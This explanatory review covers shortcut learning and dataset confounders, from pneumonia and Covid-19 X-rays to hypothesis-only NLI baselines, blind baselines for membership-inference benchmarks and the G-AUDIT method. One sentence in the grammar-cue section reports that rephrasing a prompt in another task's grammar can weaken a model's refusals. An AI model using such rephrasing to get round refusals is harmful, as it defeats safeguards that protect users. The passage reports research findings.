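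The study compared five remedies. Group DRO trains the model to do better on the group where it does worst, and DFR retrains only the model's last layer on a small balanced set. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both look for the direction in the model's activations that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for being sensitive to it. CFKD alters images until the model's decision changes and adds the altered images to the training data. The two ClArC methods and CFKD, which all draw on explanations of the model, generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent.

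Every method except CFKD needs to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore ran those methods twice, once with the true labels for the cue and once with labels from SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every image and clusters the heatmaps. If a model judges some faces by the mouth and others by the watermark, their heatmaps should fall into different clusters. SpRAy had trouble when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation. When such images were scarce, the validation sets also contained too few of them to show which settings worked, so the methods were hardest to apply where the correlation was strongest.

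### A planted link between grammar and subject

Language models can also learn cues from grammar rather than from particular words. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied the link between a prompt's grammar and its subject. They took facts derived from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works, and assigned each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for example, always appeared in sentences built like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 such examples.

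They then varied the prompts. When they kept the grammar for that type of fact, the models completed 92% to 94% of the training sentences correctly. Replacing key words with antonyms changed the meaning of the sentence, but the models still gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. Putting the fact into the grammar of another type reduced accuracy to between 40% and 51%. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 1 billion. Random words in the right grammatical order produced the answer at most 24% of the time, so grammar alone was not sufficient.

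The design exaggerates the effect to some extent. The deliberately neutral wording left grammar as almost the only clue to which fact about Paris was wanted, so a model that learned to use it was doing what the examples required. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training data teach it.

Shaib and colleagues tested models already in use on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions written from fixed templates. When judging the sentiment of tweets from prompts with synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% with a familiar template and 48% with an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. They also found that writing a prompt in the grammar of another kind of task can weaken a model's refusals.

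These drops are harder to interpret than the planted ones. The authors called a template familiar if the model had answered the original prompt correctly with it, and unfamiliar otherwise. A reworded prompt will often fail where the original failed, so part of the difference comes from the definition. By their own criteria, a model that relies on grammar should also keep its score when antonyms replace the key words. OLMo-2 dropped to 46% with antonyms, even with the familiar template, which would fit reliance on particular words at least as well as reliance on grammar. OLMo-2 is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the tasks, so the authors call their GPT-4o results speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

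## Confounders found in medicine and science

Unless researchers planted a confounding cue themselves, they usually discover it only after a model has scored well and someone has asked why. Many of the well-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers often pool data from several hospitals and a model that learns a wrong rule can harm patients.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

A real case closely resembles the example of the two hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

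The hidden variable was the hospital system. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker, since most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling also differed, because the program that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from written reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Differences in patients and labelling may both have contributed to the gap, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

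The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The score for both together was higher than either because the AUC compares pairs of patients. By the paper's figures, nearly three quarters of the pairs in the joint test set matched a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A model gets all of these pairs right if it ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. A rule that did only this, without looking at any image, scored 0.861. Calculating that figure requires only a list of hospitals and diagnoses, so it could have been done before training a network, but the authors added it only after external review.

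They also trained a network to identify the hospital system from the image, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have been enough, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that image processing or file compression could leave such traces.

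To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on the same two systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
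| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Unequal pneumonia rates raised the pooled model's score on the original systems, making it look much better than it was, but did not raise its score in Indiana. They may have lowered it there, but Indiana contributed only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. With the natural rates, the network trained on both systems had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than networks trained on data from the NIH (0.725) or Mount Sinai (0.756) alone.

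A model trained on data from a single hospital can still have this problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network was given 6,254 portable X-rays and correctly identified whether each was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

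### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that many of these groups took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

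They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays, which served as negatives. Their network did well on held-out images but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also fell sharply when they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset. This was less expected, because the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and were published by the same research team. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

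The researchers tested some other possible causes of the fall in performance. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals, so the size of the network did not cause the fall. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. X-rays in published figures probably show clear signs of it, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The performance gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19.

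Heatmaps suggested that the network was using the letters that mark left and right, so the authors swapped these markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of Covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds as much, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. The authors tested only one pair of images, so the result shows that a marker can determine a prediction, but not how often this happens.

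The network could probably have learned something about the disease too. When the authors trained a separate image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, the generator changed the markers and the edges of the images, but also made the lungs cloudier, as Covid-19 does.

The study trained its own networks by the published method instead of testing the ones that earlier groups had reported. Its results are therefore strong evidence against that way of assembling data, but only indirect evidence about any particular published model.

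### Covid-19 in recorded voices

Other researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from recordings of coughs and speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers reporting evidence that this could work, 44 of which had scores above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people in England with laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom were infected. Each person coughed, exhaled sharply and read out a sentence. With a random split into training and test data, the best network detected infection from the spoken sentence with an AUC of 0.846.

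The hidden variable was whether people had symptoms, and recruitment tied it closely to infection. Many participants came from the national testing service, which most people used because they felt ill. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a higher share of them were uninfected. The correlation between having symptoms and being infected was 0.66 among people recruited based on symptoms, compared with an estimated 0.15 in a general population with 2% infected. This is selection bias, because infection and symptoms both affected who entered the dataset.

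Matching, a standard method in epidemiology, exposed the confounder. The researcher sorts people into groups that are alike in every recorded respect that might matter, then keeps equal numbers of cases and non-cases in each group. In the two-hospital example, hospital A has 400 ill patients and 100 well ones, so the researcher keeps 100 of each, and does the same for hospital B. Among the remaining 400 patients, predicting illness from the hospital is right only 50% of the time, while predicting it from the shadow on the lung is still right 75% of the time. The drawback is that matching discards 600 patients.

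Coppock and colleagues matched infected and uninfected people in the test set on age, gender, recruitment channel and six questions about symptoms and asthma. This left 907 people in each group, and the network's AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619.

Some of the lost accuracy was genuine, because Covid-19 does cause coughs, and matching on coughs removes this true effect along with the exaggerated one. The 0.619 measures how much a voice reveals beyond what people could report about themselves. The researchers chose this standard because a questionnaire is easier to use than a recording. In a simulated general population, where 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, a model using only symptoms and personal details scored 0.757, and the audio network scored 0.733. A model using the recording as well as symptoms and personal details scored slightly higher, at 0.787.

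The symptoms may have kept the network from learning a subtler sign, as colour did with the handwritten digits. The authors tested this by also training the network on matched data, but the AUC rose only to 0.635. The matched training set had only 5,198 people, but the result does not support the idea that the voices held a strong sign of infection that the network had missed.

Even the remaining AUC of 0.619 may not reflect infection alone. In an exploratory test with a simpler classifier, the authors replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. If the classifier had been detecting only infection, its AUC should have dropped to 0.5. It fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that some unrecorded difference, such as the room or the recording conditions, still separated the groups. The authors do not consider this conclusive.

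### Scanners of the same model

Buying identical equipment may not avoid these problems. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examined four scanners of the same model. Photoacoustic scanners send laser pulses into the body and record the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The deep learning models were meant to recognise peripheral artery disease, which reduces blood flow to the legs, from images of the calf.

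The hidden variable was the individual scanner. Broken sensors left streaks in one machine's images, and in another machine every eighth sensor responded slightly too early. Even after these and other faults were corrected, a network could still tell two of the scanners apart perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. It scored 0.98 when given patches of tissue only 3 millimetres across, imaged at several wavelengths. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

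They then trained disease classifiers on datasets with different degrees of association between scanner and diagnosis. They measured the association with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no association and 1 or −1 when one scanner imaged all the patients and the other all the healthy volunteers. In a dataset with equal numbers of patients and volunteers and equal use of both scanners, a phi of 0.5 or −0.5 means that one scanner imaged three quarters of the patients and the other three quarters of the volunteers. A classifier trained on data with this imbalance did well when the test data had the same imbalance or a stronger one, but its AUC fell as the imbalance weakened or reversed. Bias was already measurable at a phi of 0.25 (a split of 62.5% to 37.5%), and at a phi of 1 the classifier sorted people entirely by scanner.

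When scanner and diagnosis were unrelated in the training data, the classifier performed about equally well on both machines, even though the scanner was just as easy to recognise. Bender and colleagues distinguish a cue's utility, or how well it predicts the diagnosis, from its detectability, or how easily it can be recognised. These correspond roughly to predictivity and availability in the planted tests, and a cue needs both to become a shortcut. Correcting the images reduced visible artefacts but left the scanner easy to detect, whereas balancing the data removed its utility.

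The imbalance was artificial, so the study shows what would happen in a badly planned trial rather than uncovering an error in an existing one. The two scanners were also different versions of the model, and scanners of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

### Labels that an image should not reveal

A model's score is easier to interpret if you know how well a model can predict an unrelated label from the same images. In 2024, Brandon Hill and two colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital group, tested two such labels, whether patients drank beer and whether they ate refried beans. They trained networks to predict these from more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

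The researchers attribute these scores to shortcuts, not to chance or a real effect of eating beans on the knee. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the network could also learn the year in which an X-ray was made. Diet might be linked to the image through a patient's sex, background or place of treatment, but the scores alone don't show which. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) adds that heatmaps accompanied the predictions, so a model can produce a map of the evidence even when the image should contain none.

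Nobody believed the claimed skill in the first place, and the case is useful as a control. The network reached 0.73 on a label with no plausible medical basis, so a similar score on a plausible label, such as early joint disease, would not by itself show that a network had found anything medical.

In materials science, researchers identify crystals by the pattern of peaks in the X-rays they scatter. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* described a Case Western Reserve University comparison of two neural networks trained on 250 measured patterns. One achieved high accuracy using noise, and only the other used the relevant physical signals. Noise can help a network identify crystals if it varies with the right answer, for instance because researchers measured different materials under different conditions.

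### What an external test can miss

Testing a model at a site that supplied none of the training data is the most direct way to find out whether it works elsewhere. But this exposes a shortcut only if the link between cue and label differs at the new site.

Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Suppose that two hospitals each have 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, and that 80 of them at each hospital show a tube. A model that detects only tubes will find 80% of the cases at both, so a test at the second hospital will seem to confirm that it works. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated, it will find none. Tubes appear in the X-rays from both hospitals because doctors at both treat collapsed lungs the same way, so adding more hospitals to the test would not expose the problem.

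DeGrave and colleagues found signs of the same problem in their own external test. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either is related to Covid-19 in both places, it raises the external score too. They had already attributed half of their model's performance to shortcuts that failed in Spain. Some of the other half could come from shortcuts that still worked there, so they conclude that only a minority came from signs of the disease. They did not measure how much the shortcuts that still worked contributed.

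Symptoms are a shared confounder of this kind in voice recordings. In an earlier dataset that Coppock and colleagues used to check their results, 84% of the infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of the uninfected. Its creators had roughly balanced age and gender, but not symptoms. A model that detects symptoms would therefore do better than chance on both datasets. Comparing the audio network with a model that used symptoms and personal details directly revealed the weakness. On the earlier dataset, the audio network scored 0.68, while the other model scored 0.81.

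A poor external result is also ambiguous, because the new hospital may have milder cases or its doctors may label them differently. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on carelessly labelled images could score higher elsewhere if the new test set contains only clear examples.

### Choosing between the checks

Researchers can check whether the input predicts its source before they train a diagnostic model, and they need only a record of where each example came from. But a model may not use a cue even if it is detectable, as the balanced photoacoustic data demonstrate. The pneumonia study was more persuasive because it combined this check with the disease rates at each hospital and then varied those rates.

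Matching removes the association between the confounder and the outcome, so it can expose a confounder that every site shares. However, it works only for recorded variables and needs both cases and non-cases in each group. DeGrave and colleagues' dataset had no positive images from the NIH and no negative images from its other source, so matching by source would have left nothing to analyse.

Hiding the relevant part of an image can reveal shortcuts without a list of possible confounders. If a model can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs covered, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) used this test and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. It found no sign of a shortcut in the scores for detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye. A shortcut is still possible there, because a cue may lie inside the region that doctors examine. For example, a difference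 in colour balance between two cameras would affect the whole picture.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate

None of these studies shows how common confounders are. The voice researchers counted 93 papers with promising results but did not test the models. In the pneumonia study, performance was significantly worse on external data in three of five comparisons, but all five involved the same three hospital systems.

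A failure enters the literature only if somebody has the data to retest a model, decides to do so and finds the result worth publishing. This could make the problem look more common than it is, because checks that find nothing are less likely to be published, or rarer, because most studies in medical imaging do not report any test for shortcuts. The known cases probably over-represent cues that people can see once they look, such as letters, metal tokens and inverted colours, because subtler cues such as traces of file compression are much easier to overlook.

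The most frequently repeated story of this kind may never have happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs. It works perfectly on held-out pictures but fails in the field, because the tanks were photographed on cloudy days and the scenes without tanks on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Other versions reverse the weather or replace it with the time of day. The story can't be traced to a paper, a dataset or a documented experiment, so it is a legend and can't serve as evidence. Estimating how often real datasets have such faults requires systematic audits, which apply the same tests to many datasets, including those that nobody suspects.

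## Tests that use only labels, metadata or part of the input

The partial-input baseline is one of the easiest audits to run. An analyst removes a part of the input that the task requires, trains a classifier on the rest, and checks whether it beats chance. If it does, the remaining input contains information about the label that it should not. The analyst doesn't need a list of suspected cues or access to the model that developers eventually train.

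### Guessing the label from one sentence

The best-known results come from natural language inference, the task of sorting sentence pairs into entailment, neutral and contradiction. To create SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three new sentences (the hypotheses): one definitely true (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). "She is asleep" could be any of the three, depending on the caption, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

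In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

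The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a sentence that had to be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added an adjective or a purpose. For a false one, they used a negation or an activity such as sleeping, which contradicts almost anything a person in a photograph might be doing. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. No single word is enough to predict many labels, though, since each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of the contradictions.

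Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, which gives better evidence of how common the problem is than a single case report. Their classifier clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six of the ten. The gap was largest where people had written the hypotheses. On SNLI, the classifier's accuracy was 69.0%, against 34.3% for the most common label. On the other four datasets, it did no better than always choosing the most common label.

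On one of the six datasets, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that used both sentences (80.6%). A typical hypothesis in that dataset is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and anyone who knows what judges do could guess that it is true. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, but the baseline's score doesn't show whether the classifier used such knowledge or a quirk of the dataset.

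### What a good or bad score shows

A low score does not clear a dataset, because a baseline can detect only patterns within the part of the input it sees. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting two code words in each SNLI pair. The premise received A, C or E and the hypothesis B, D or F, and the combination determined the label:

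| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help a classifier that sees only one of the sentences, but a classifier that sees both can look up every label from the pair of code words without understanding either sentence.

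Feng and colleagues found a weaker pattern of this kind in the unaltered dataset. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only version got wrong. One of those examples had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", which the model correctly labelled a contradiction when given the premise's last noun, "camera". In the similar training examples they retrieved, people near a camera were usually smiling. They call this an artifact because one noun seems useless to a human reader, although people do tend to smile at cameras.

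Developers can also use partial-input classifiers to filter a dataset while they build it. They did this for SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, by selecting wrong answers that a group of such classifiers could not spot. BERT, a stronger model that saw the full input, then solved the test easily. Feng and colleagues warn that this kind of filtering may make a dataset just hard enough to fool the classifiers used as filters.

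Removing the examples that a baseline solves can create new biases. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become a cue for them. They suggest balancing cues across the classes instead.

A baseline's score is also hard to interpret without the score of a model trained on the full input. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, a hypothesis-only model scored 42.6%, well below the hypothesis-only scores on SNLI. But the same type of model scored only 43.3% with both sentences, so the premise added almost nothing. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the test examples.

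A high score on such a test does not show that a model trained on the full input uses the cue. Gururangan and colleagues, who thought that models did use it, divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. This gap does not by itself measure how much the model relies on the cue, because the examples that the classifier got wrong may simply be more difficult or have wrong labels.

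Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, designed a more direct test. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a green field, so they rewrote the premise to put the girl and the ox in the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the old label, which was now wrong.

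RoBERTa, a language model trained on the ordinary SNLI data, was right on 76% to 90% of the rewritten examples in five of the six types of label change, but on only 42% in the sixth, from neutral to entailment. These figures are rough because each type had just 50 examples, but a simple word-based model given both sentences scored only 16% overall. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise in most cases, although a hypothesis-only version could reach 70% on the original test. The result may not carry over to other models. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that whether models rely on part of the input depends on the task and the data.

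### Blind tests of benchmarks

Researchers can use the same idea to expose faults in a benchmark, by withholding what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts the text's words. People use such attacks to look for copyrighted books, private records or leaked test questions. To measure how well an attack works, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members).

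WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The date is a confounder because it determines both whether a text could have been in the training data and what the text is about. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested classifiers that do not query the language model. The simplest rule labelled a text a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the non-members, this rule caught 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack caught 43.2%. A classifier that used all the words caught 94.7%.

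They found similar problems in all eight benchmarks they tested. This table gives AUC as a percentage. "Caught at 1%" is the share of members identified when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged, and guessing would catch 1%.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | caught at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
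| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | caught at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | caught at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | caught at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | caught at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these benchmarks included precautions. One compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, so that the dates would hardly differ. But GPT-4 came out in the middle of March, and its name was about 25 times as common in the March papers as in the February ones. The precautions in LAION-MI, a collection of captioned images, were to translate the non-member captions into English and then select examples that were, on average, hard for a classifier to tell apart. The blind classifier still identified some members by their unusual captions, including ones with stray Russian letters.

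Das and colleagues conclude that results on these benchmarks provide no evidence about whether a model leaks its training data. As with the language tests, a blind classifier's success means the benchmark can't rule out that the attacks relied on dates or words, but it doesn't prove that they did.

*FiMMIA* (2025) tested several newer benchmarks with simple classifiers and found that most still had severe differences between members and non-members. LAION-MI was mostly unaffected, although Das and colleagues had found a weakness in its captions with a blind classifier. The two findings may be compatible, because that classifier looked for rare giveaways, which have little effect on an average score.

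Researchers have begun to build the blind test into the benchmark. *CheckMIABench* (2026) uses models whose makers shuffled the training data and recorded the order. It takes a version of the model saved partway through training and treats data used before that point as members and data used after it as non-members. Shuffling makes the two sets alike, and the software includes blind attacks to confirm this.

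*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead matched members and non-members of OLMo 2's training data by vocabulary and length, and by date and quality where possible. A blind classifier that used only words then had an average AUC of 0.50, which is what guessing would give. The best of 18 attacks reached 0.68, so the models do reveal something about their training data, but much less than the older benchmarks suggested. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two sets, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42. This shows that the attacks' own scores respond to differences between the texts, which Das and colleagues had no evidence for.

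When researchers can't match the datasets, they can subtract the blind score. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same attack on a second model trained on entirely different data. Any success against the second model must come from differences between the datasets, so only the additional accuracy against the first model counts as evidence of membership.

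Researchers have also applied blind tests to benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Some of these benchmarks measure how well a model can find the step where a failed run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position in the run. In τ-bench, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label followed a convention and usually marked where the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step was often right. When the researchers counted only the failures with a confirmed step, position gave almost no help. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the older warning that such a baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that the AI judges under test use it.

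### Measuring utility and detectability

A partial-input baseline works best when the input has separate parts, such as two sentences. X-rays and photographs of moles have no such parts, but medical datasets often include metadata that an auditor can test instead. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed a method for this, first as Data AUDIT in 2023 and then as G-AUDIT in 2025. Both versions score each recorded attribute for utility and detectability, the two properties that Bender and colleagues distinguished in their work on scanners.

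Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, define the utility of an attribute A for a label Y as their mutual information:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The difference between them is how much the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. In the two-hospital example, knowing the hospital reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis by 0.278 bits. The method then rescales this difference so that chance associations score about 0 and an attribute that fully determines the label scores 1. This step needs only a table of labels and metadata.

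To measure detectability, the auditor trains a network to predict the attribute from the image. The auditor divides the dataset into, say, three parts, trains on two and predicts the attribute for the third, then repeats this until every image has a prediction Â from a network that did not train on it. The formula is

detectability = CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

This conditional mutual information measures how much the prediction reveals about the true attribute among images with the same label. The restriction to one label matters because a network can guess an attribute by recognising the disease. Suppose the scans contained no trace of the hospital. A network that diagnosed perfectly could still guess "hospital A" for every ill patient and "hospital B" for every well one, and be right 80% of the time. Among ill patients alone, however, it would always guess A, which reveals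 nothing about the true hospital, so the detectability would be zero.

A worthless prediction can still score slightly above zero on a finite sample. Pavlak and colleagues therefore recompute the score many times after swapping attribute values between similar examples, which breaks any real link between attribute and image. They count the attribute as detectable if the original score is higher than 95% of the recomputed ones.

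### Planted cues in skin images

To test the method, Pavlak and colleagues planted cues in HAM10000, a public collection of skin images from two sites. After removing repeated pictures of the same lesion, they had 7,387 images, each labelled malignant or benign.

They first checked the method for false alarms. They invented an attribute that correlated with the diagnosis to varying degrees but had no effect on the images. When the correlation was fairly strong, networks predicted the attribute well above chance, so accuracy alone would have suggested that it was visible in the images. The conditional score was indistinguishable from zero in every case.

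A second test measured sensitivity by adding random noise to some images regardless of the diagnosis. At a noise strength of 0.05, networks identified the noisy images perfectly, and the conditional score was 0.997 out of 1. At 0.01, their AUC fell to 0.71 and the conditional score to 0.05, but the method still flagged the noise as detectable. At 0.001, their AUC was 0.53, close to guessing, and the method did not flag the noise.

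They also trained models to diagnose the lesions after planting cues that were more common in malignant images. They tested the models on a worst-case set in which every benign image had the cue and no malignant image did. With heavy image compression as the cue, the AUC fell below 0.5 as the cue's utility increased, so the models tended to rank benign lesions as more dangerous than malignant ones.

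The method correctly classified the cue as visible in 32 of 36 combinations of cue and strength of association. All four misses involved very light compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among cues with the same utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in AUC. The rank correlations were between 0.72 and 0.80, where 1 would mean that ranking the cues by detectability and by drop in AUC gave the same order. This is the best evidence that the two scores help predict what a model will learn, although the researchers designed the cues.

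Finally, they applied the method to HAM10000's existing attributes. Image source caused the most concern, followed by skin colour, the presence of a ruler and ink marks made by doctors. They left age, sex and lesion position out of this ranking because these are medically relevant. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how such a pattern can arise in a dataset from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and often placed a ruler beside the lesion, while the other was a general practice with a different camera. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that one model produced 40% more false positives when ink marks were visible.

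### Extending the audit to text and tables

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. ICT Health reported in July 2026 that the study had appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

In the extension, how detectability is measured depends on whether the label influences the input or the input influences the label. A skin disease changes the image, so the auditor should compare images with the same diagnosis, as before. G-AUDIT does this by training a separate network for each diagnosis. In other tasks, the input influences the label. If the input describes a patient's diseases and the label is whether the patient died, looking only at patients who died would create a false link between disease and injury, as in Hernán and colleagues' example of heart patients. In such tasks, G-AUDIT measures detectability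 without conditioning on the label, using plain mutual information, MI(A; Â).

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out images with missing attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
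| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest scores describe how the picture was made rather than the patient, and probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. Networks could detect the original height and width even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, so the original format must have left other traces. Age was nearly as informative as the year but much harder to detect. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but was not informative about the diagnosis in this dataset.

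A utility of 0.05 sounds negligible, and the scale gives little idea of the possible harm. The researchers therefore added a calibration step, which measures the damage that a perfectly visible cue with the same utility could do:

1. They give every malignant image a watermark or similar mark, and no benign image.
2. They reverse this for a random share of the images. The more they reverse, the lower the utility.
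3. They train a diagnostic model on the result and test it on images with the same association between mark and diagnosis.
4. They test it again with the mark on every benign image and on no malignant one, and record how far the AUC falls.

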